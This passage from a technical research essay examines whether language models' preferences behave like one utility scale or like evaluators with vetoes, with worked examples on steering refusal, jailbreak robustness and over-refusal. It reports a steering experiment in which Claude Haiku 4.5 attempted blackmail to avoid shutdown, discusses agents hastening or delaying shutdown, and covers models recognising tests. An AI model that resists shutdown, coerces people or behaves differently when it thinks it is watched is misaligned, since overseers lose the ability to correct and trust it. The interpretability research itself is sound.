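The first set of choices is circular, and the second ranks B above A above C. The average ranks A above B above C, which matches neither set. Wasson and colleagues also found that the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of their individual ones. They ran the models without reasoning, and reasoning might have made the choices more consistent.

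The scale also depends on the character the model is playing. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as different politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, its preferences correlated slightly negatively with its usual ones (r = −0.15). The original preference vector still weakly predicted the character's preferences (r = 0.24) and still steered its choices. Gemma therefore seems to reuse some of the same machinery to value tasks differently.

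### What forced choice hides

A veto returns the system to a default action, but a prompt that allows only "A" or "B" as an answer has no default. Sofroniew and colleagues also began the model's reply with an opening bracket and compared only the logits for the two letters, so their measurement could not detect a refusal.

Allowing a neutral answer can change the result. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries. When they added "No preference" as a midpoint, it chose that answer for every pair. They conclude that the ranking of countries was largely a product of how the question was asked. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. The neutral answer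 could be a polite response learned in training, and it doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or unable to compare the options.

Those two states matter here because a committee with vetoes produces the second. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell extend the pizza example to two members with these utilities:

| Member | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
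|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both sub-objectives rank pepperoni above mushroom, but they conflict on how anchovy compares with either. No ordinary utility function can represent this, because treating each conflict as a tie would make anchovy equal to both mushroom and pepperoni, and so make those two equal to each other.

A random-utility model can represent the committee's choices almost perfectly. Suppose the committee, when forced to choose, takes the first option listed whenever its members disagree. Averaged over both orders, anchovy then wins half the time against both mushroom and pepperoni. Give cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni and sausage average utilities of −30, −1, 0, 1 and 30, with a standard deviation of 10 for anchovy and 0.5 for the rest. The model predicts that pepperoni beats anchovy 54% of the time, anchovy beats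 mushroom 54% of the time, and pepperoni beats mushroom 99.8% of the time. Every other choice is more than 99% certain. A researcher who saw this fit would conclude that the system was unsure how much it liked anchovy, although the system consists of two members with fixed tastes and a veto each.

Mazeika and colleagues found models that always chose "A", or always "B", when they had no clear preference. They interpret this as indifference, because averaging over both orders of the options improved the fit. The committee would behave the same way, and averaging would improve the fit for it too.

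A veto can also fit a utility scale without leaving gaps. If one evaluator always puts harmful options last and the other options are ranked by helpfulness, the result is a complete ranking, and any complete ranking of a finite list has a utility function. That function would give the blocked options the lowest values. An outbidding test could still expose the veto. Many outcomes on the list, such as receiving a kayak, would give an evaluator nothing to block.

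Fitting weights to separate criteria has the same limitation. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) notes that vetoes and strict priorities need a different specification from a weighted sum. Adding a zero point to the scale helps only partly. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which Ren and colleagues located a point that separates options with positive value from those with negative value. This provides something like a default, but the zero applies to an option's total value, whereas a veto needs a threshold for one consideration.

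### Offering "neither" and small improvements

A better test would restore the default and then try to buy the model out of it. It could run as follows:

1. Give the model one option to keep, and offer to swap it for another. Repeat with the roles reversed.
2. Where it declines both swaps, find a small extra that it reliably accepts when added to what it already has.
3. Add that extra to the option on offer, in each direction.
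4. Increase only the benefit that favours the swap, leaving the suspected objection unchanged.

In the pizza example, the committee has mushroom and declines to switch to anchovy. Adding an extra worth 0.2 to each member raises anchovy's value to John to 1.2, but he values mushroom at 2, so he still objects. An extra that only David values never changes John's vote.

| Offer | Near-tie on one scale | Committee with vetoes |
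|---|---|---|
| Plain swap, in either direction | May decline | Declines |
| Swap plus a small extra that both value | Accepts | Declines |
| Swap plus a large extra that only David values | Accepts | Declines at any size |

The second step guards against a false result. A system with a single scale might decline small gains because it swaps only when the gain exceeds some minimum, but it would also decline when the extra is offered alone. The final step distinguishes a veto from other causes of incomplete preferences, such as missing information.

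Language models may not use a "neither" option even when they should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models faced selection problems that had no solution and could answer "none of the above". GPT-5.2 chose that answer in 61% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 3%. A test for gaps would therefore need control questions where declining is clearly right.

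*Mind the Gap* (2026) comes close to the first step. It reran a set of moral dilemmas with "Equal" and "Depends" as possible answers, which at least lets a model distinguish a tie from an inability to decide. It left both answers out of the rankings and reported how often they occurred. It did not test which of these neutral answers would persist if an option were improved.

Economists have the same difficulty with people. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some pairs cannot be compared. Choice data alone only bound these utilities. With an instrumental variable (roughly, something that changes what people choose without changing what they value), researchers can reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete. The order of the options might serve as the instrument for a language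 model, but it would also affect the choices of a model that was exactly indifferent, so the small improvements would still be needed.

### Trading vetoes away

Even if training produced a committee, it might not last. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members would benefit from giving up some of their vetoes, which reverses the conclusion of Wentworth's original essay. While they keep all their vetoes, John blocks every move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks every move from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee can therefore get stuck with mushroom even though both members prefer pepperoni.

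John and David could sign a contract under which John sometimes allows the first move and David sometimes allows the second, with the two probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. Suppose that without the contract they end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 30%, and that the contract shifts ten percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni. David's average utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2 and John's from 1.9 to 2.0. Similarly, a harm evaluator might accept slightly more risk in very useful answers in return for less risk in useless ones.

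The committee can make the gain whenever it prefers one option to another and cannot compare a third with either. If no such set of three options remains, a utility function can describe its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees will tend to make internal contracts until they act like a single utility maximiser.

They present the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous. It assumes that the members expect the same future offers, and that they ignore the future when voting on a trade but consider it when signing the contract. The second assumption could be justified if a designer, evolution or the training process sets the preferences in advance. For a neural network, the argument then depends on the training reward. Training improves the reward whether or not this satisfies the network's parts, so it would favour the contract only if getting stuck lowered the reward.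 A reward that contains a veto might favour keeping one.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes the argument with several theorems. Incomplete preferences lead to bad outcomes if an agent considers one trade at a time and keeps what it has whenever it can't compare the two options. An agent can instead compare whole plans and rule out any plan that is worse than another available plan. If it knows that it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it will not plan to end with mushroom, but it still needs no preference between anchovy and the other two.

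A critic in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replied that this only moves the problem to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it may act as if its preferences were complete. Its later choices could then fit a single utility scale, even though the agent didn't use one to pick the plan.

The dispute matters in practice because some researchers want to build agents with incomplete preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have such preferences so that they remain useful without resisting shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes the goal as agents that are neutral about when shutdown happens and have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent would have a reason to fill in the missing preferences, and might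 then try to hasten or delay its shutdown.

Thornley doubts that this would defeat the proposal, because training would also teach the agent to reject any option that is worse than an alternative for some shutdown times and better for none. Spending resources to delay shutdown would break this rule, since the agent would have less to work with whenever shutdown came. The rule would not exclude a delay that used no resources.

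In a forced-choice study, the choices of an agent that Thornley's training had made neutral between early and late shutdown would fit a single utility scale. The agent would choose between the two at random, producing a 50–50 split, so the fitted scale would give them the same utility. A researcher could detect the neutrality only by slightly improving one option and finding that the split stayed the same.

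## What a veto structure implies for steering

The effect of steering depends on how a network combines its evaluators. Researchers can therefore work out what steering would do under each possible structure and choose experiments where the results would differ.

### Three evaluators with numbers

Suppose a model has a drive to help and three evaluators, for harm, privacy and deception. Each evaluator gives a request an objection score, and the model could combine the scores in three ways:

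- With an additive score, it complies if the help score exceeds the sum of the objections.
- With one shared gate, it refuses if the sum of the objections exceeds 3, whatever the help score.
- With parallel vetoes, it refuses if any single objection exceeds 2, whatever the help score.

Request A has a help score of 5 and objections of 3 for harm, 3 for privacy and 1 for deception. Request B has the same help score and an objection of 1 from each evaluator. All three structures refuse A and comply with B, but they respond differently to interventions.

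| Request and change | Additive score | Shared gate | Parallel vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | refuse (5 − 7) | refuse (7) | refuse (harm, privacy) |
| A, help raised to 9 | comply (9 − 7) | refuse (7) | refuse (harm, privacy) |
| A, harm evaluator removed | comply (5 − 4) | refuse (4) | refuse (privacy) |
| A, harm and privacy evaluators removed | comply (5 − 1) | comply (1) | comply |
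| B, unchanged | comply (5 − 3) | comply (3) | comply |
| B, deception raised to 2.5 | comply (5 − 4.5) | refuse (4.5) | refuse (deception) |
| B, every objection raised to 1.5 | comply (5 − 4.5) | refuse (4.5) | comply |

Amplifying help releases A only under the additive score. Removing the harm evaluator leaves A blocked under both a shared gate and parallel vetoes, because the remaining objections are enough to block it. The bottom row distinguishes the two, because three mild objections add up in a shared gate, but under parallel vetoes none of them passes its own threshold.

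A shared gate is easy to control because an edit to its total changes every kind of refusal. It is also fragile, since a single fault would remove every block at once.

### Stopping an action is easier than releasing it

With parallel vetoes, a single active veto stops an action, but all of them must be lifted to release it. Suppose an edit has an independent 80% chance of flipping each evaluator. Editing all three would stop request B about 99% of the time. If all three had vetoed a request, the same edits would release it only about 51% of the time. An additive score doesn't have this asymmetry, because an edit that moves the total by 3 points works equally well in either direction.

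The asymmetry affects how researchers should search for vetoes. Copying an evaluator's activations from a refused run into an answered run tests whether its veto is enough to stop the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the refusal needs that veto. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that in any circuit where either of two parts is enough to produce the behavior, only the first kind of copying finds both parts.

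Backup components complicate this. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which a backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the original component still caused a visible drop in the logits. If a second veto were already active, removing the first should cause almost no drop.

Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search on GPT-2 small and compared the results. A connection that only the restoring search finds belongs to an OR gate, one that only the corrupting search finds belongs to an AND gate, and one that both find is additive. Unless the two searches return about the same number of connections, some additive ones are misclassified. In the name-completion circuit, nearly all the inputs to each OR gate were spare copies with the same function. A committee of evaluators would need OR gates whose inputs detect different problems.

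### Steering only when a condition is met

Adding a refusal direction to every request makes a model refuse harmless ones too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, avoided this with a method called CAST, which adds the direction only when the model's activations meet a condition:

h → h + f(s)αv.

Here v is the refusal direction, α is the steering strength, and s measures how closely the activation h aligns with a second direction, the condition vector. The switch f is 1 if s is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised the refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful requests, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones.

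Lee and colleagues also joined conditions with "or", so that a request about either hate speech or legal advice triggered a refusal. This resembles parallel vetoes, but only the detection is all-or-nothing. Meeting either condition adds a fixed push towards refusal, which a strong enough opposite push could cancel. When they combined rules that added refusals with rules that removed them, the added refusals became less reliable. Both kinds of rule use the same direction with opposite signs, so they cancel on a request that triggers both, whereas a veto would override the other rule.

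The switch may not measure harm either. Lee and colleagues chose its layer, its threshold, and whether it turns on above or below that threshold by searching for the settings that best separated two sets of prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, it turned on when alignment with the "harmful" condition vector was below 0.048, so low alignment marked a request as harmful.

A fixed threshold can also fail when the same signal is weaker in a new setting. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages but only 43.9% in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Khmer. A harm direction found in the first group still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second, but the scores were lower. Adding more of the direction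 restored many refusals, and the languages with less data needed a larger amount.

Aziz and colleagues therefore recalibrated the switch with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. Their method adds the harm direction when a classifier detects harm and removes it otherwise. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests reached 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for CAST given the same data. The model still answered some harmful requests after the addition, so a weak harm signal was not the only cause of failure.

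Other successors make the intervention more selective. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) steers each coordinate of the activation only if its current value is more typical of unwanted text than of acceptable text. This lowered toxic output in Gemma-3 4B from 6.52% to 0.48%, while a method that only chose when to steer lowered it to 3.52%. Both methods reduced the model's abilities by similar amounts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that weakens steering on prompts unlike the examples used to build the steering vector. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses an internal refusal signal to decide when to steer, then moves the reply from the default refusal towards a constructive alternative.

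### Strengthening detection and refusal heads

CAST adds a gate from outside, but researchers can also strengthen the parts that a model already uses to refuse. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) did this in six models in *From Detection to Refusal*. They first compared prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", to find detection heads, the attention heads that attend much more to the word when it is harmful. Refusal heads write along the refusal direction while the model replies, and "safety neurons" in the MLP layers do the same.

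To test whether detection feeds refusal, the researchers swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts in a pair and measured the refusal heads' output. Inserting the harmful prompt's signal into the harmless run closed 39% to 71% of the gap between the runs in five models, while the reverse swap closed only 20% to 35%. In Llama 3, the figures were 18% and under 1%.

In all six models, adding a harm signal therefore had more effect than removing one, as we would expect if the detectors work in parallel. The same pattern would also arise if the detectors' signals added up and the response levelled off, because the first units of harm signal would then have the most effect. The survey study by Zahraei and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry for whole-layer activations, which turned refusals into answers far more often than answers into refusals.

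Chu and colleagues next doubled the output of the detection and refusal heads and multiplied the safety neurons' output by 1.5. The table shows how often three of the models avoided a harmful reply under ADV-LLM, a strong jailbreak method.

| Parts strengthened | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 9% | 8% |
| Detection heads | 37% | 26% | 50% |
| Refusal heads | 54% | 16% | 15% |
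| Safety neurons | 23% | 12% | 42% |
| Detection and refusal heads | 89% | 48% | 19% |
| All three | 27% | 68% | 29% |

In Llama 3 and Mistral, strengthening the detection heads and refusal heads together produced a larger gain than the sum of the gains from strengthening each alone. If detection feeds refusal, the gains should compound this way, because a doubled signal passes through doubled refusal heads. A threshold could also produce this result.

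The declines are harder to explain. Also scaling the safety neurons in Llama 3 cut safe replies from 89% to 27%, and also scaling the refusal heads in Qwen3 cut them from 50% to 19%. None of the three structures predicts this, because in all three, strengthening an objection never turns a refusal into compliance. The extra scaling probably damaged something else that refusal depends on. Under another attack, Llama 3 gave safe replies 99% of the time when both kinds of head were doubled, but 8% when both were quadrupled.

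Stronger blocking also causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Chu and colleagues made the best combination permanent in each model and tested it on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky. Refusals rose in five of the six models. The largest rise was in Mistral, from 31.6% to 48.3%. Refusals fell in Llama 2, from 69.4% to 64.2%. Chu and colleagues call the changes marginal, but a rise of almost 17 points would matter to users.

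Parallel vetoes make over-refusal more likely because their false alarms accumulate. If each of three evaluators independently blocks 5% of harmless requests by mistake, together they block 14%. Ten such evaluators would block 40%. If the evaluators' scores are added instead, a request's usefulness can outweigh a mild false alarm.

### Features that look alike but steer differently

Choosing which part to strengthen is difficult because a feature's label may not reveal what the feature causes. In preliminary work from May 2026, Goel and colleagues at Anthropic examined two features that were both active on the word "green" and seemed to promote the same words. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing.

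The two features differed in which later features they influenced. The effective feature connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and inhibiting it changed the model's code for green into the code for blue.

To test whether connections predict steering more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group using different information. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

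| Information about each feature | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream connections gave better predictions than the list of promoted words, but the predictions were still poor. A suspected veto feature that is active on harmful requests might therefore only represent harm, so a researcher should check whether it connects to features that produce a refusal.

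Goel and colleagues also compared several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a fictional scenario, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, but it usually recognised the scenario as a test and refused. Amplifying one feature made it attempt blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. Only the effective feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. The amplified desperation may have outweighed the refusal, but the steering could also have stopped the model from recognising the test.

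### Neurons shared by test awareness and refusal

Recognising a test and refusing can depend on the same neurons. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (November 2026) studied reasoning models that sometimes write that they are probably being tested. The researchers identified the neurons whose activity differed most between those sentences and the rest of the reasoning, then fixed each of these neurons at its average value outside those sentences.

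Fixing 5,000 neurons lowered the rate of stated test awareness to at most 1.4%. Before the edit, it ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even on questions where the model didn't mention a test either with or without the edit, so the loss of those statements doesn't explain the drop in refusals. On those questions, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered them to 54.5%.

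The neurons might affect refusal by writing directly along the refusal direction. To test this, Feng and colleagues repeated the edit but left each layer's output along that direction unchanged. Stated test awareness stayed low, but some of the refusals returned. They estimate that the direct effect on the refusal direction accounts for 48% to 57% of the lost refusals, and the drop in stated test awareness for 4% to 10%. The rest could come from unstated awareness of the test or from other internal changes.

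The two functions are partly separable, since fixing only 1,000 neurons greatly reduced stated awareness but left refusals near their normal level. With larger edits, a researcher could mistake the side effect for a veto. In the worked example, suppose an edit aimed at the deception evaluator also lowers request A's harm and privacy scores from 3 to 2. With parallel vetoes, the model would now comply, and the researcher might conclude that the deception evaluator had been blocking A, although its score was always below the threshold. Weakening the attention layer that opposes refusal in Sarvam-30B poses a similar problem, because it also makes ordinary text less fluent.

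### Practical rules for testing a veto

Measure the whole dose curve. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved for a simplified model that the probability of most words rises, peaks and then falls as steering gets stronger, and they observed similar behaviour in eleven language models. This can happen without a veto. If steering at strength α adds αm to a word's logit, where m differs between words, the slope of that word's probability p is

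dp/dα = p(m − m̄),

where m̄ is the average of m over all words, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering raises m̄, and once m̄ passes m, the word becomes less likely. Suppose "Sure", "However" and "Sorry" start with logits of 2, 0 and −2 and have m values of 0, 1 and 2. The probability of "However" is 12% at α = 0, 33% at α = 2 and 12% again at α = 4. A fall at high doses, such as the one in Mythos Preview's risk feature, is therefore weak evidence of a separate objection.

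Comparing settings at a single dose can also be misleading. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared the same steering in chat and in agent tasks. In all five cases that met the criteria for comparison, steering affected the agent more than chat at some doses and less at others. Llama-3.1-8B reached the midpoint of its response at a dose of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 as an agent, while in one Qwen2.5-7B experiment the midpoint fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 as an agent.

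Doses also need a common scale, because activation length varies greatly between layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of that length. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), activations in a small model were about 2.5 times longer at layer 24 than at layer 22, and the paper attributes a collapse in steering there to the stronger effective dose. The text's coherence should be plotted on the same graph, since *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that coherence fell steadily even at doses where the intended trait was still increasing. Some methods set the dose automatically. The one in *Knowing without Acting* (2026), for example, reduces steering as the model approaches the target state. Such methods are useful for control, but a researcher has to record the doses to recover the curve.

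Vary two signals together. Suppose the probability of complying is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − o))),

where d is the strength of the drive to help and o is the objection. The table starts with an objection of 2. It then compares raising the objection to 4 with adding a veto that blocks 75% of runs.

| Drive d | Objection of 2 | Objection of 4 | Objection of 2, with a veto in 75% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
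| 0 | 12% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 13% |
| 4 | 88% | 50% | 22% |
| 6 | 98% | 88% | 25% |
| 8 | over 99% | 98% | 25% |

Up to a dose of d = 2, the larger objection and the veto look almost the same. At higher doses, the larger objection only shifts the curve 2 units along the dose axis, while the veto lowers its maximum. A researcher who tests one strong dose against one level of objection can't tell whether the curve has shifted or flattened.

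Researchers should check that the intervention uses the model's natural pathway. The edited values should stay within the range that ordinary prompts produce, and the effect should travel through the connections that normally carry the signal, as it did in the transmission circuit for refusal in Qwen2.5-7B. If the edit might also affect refusal directly, they can repeat it with the refusal component held fixed, as Feng and colleagues did. The same control would improve an outbidding test, because strengthening the drive to help then could not succeed just by weakening the refusal signal.
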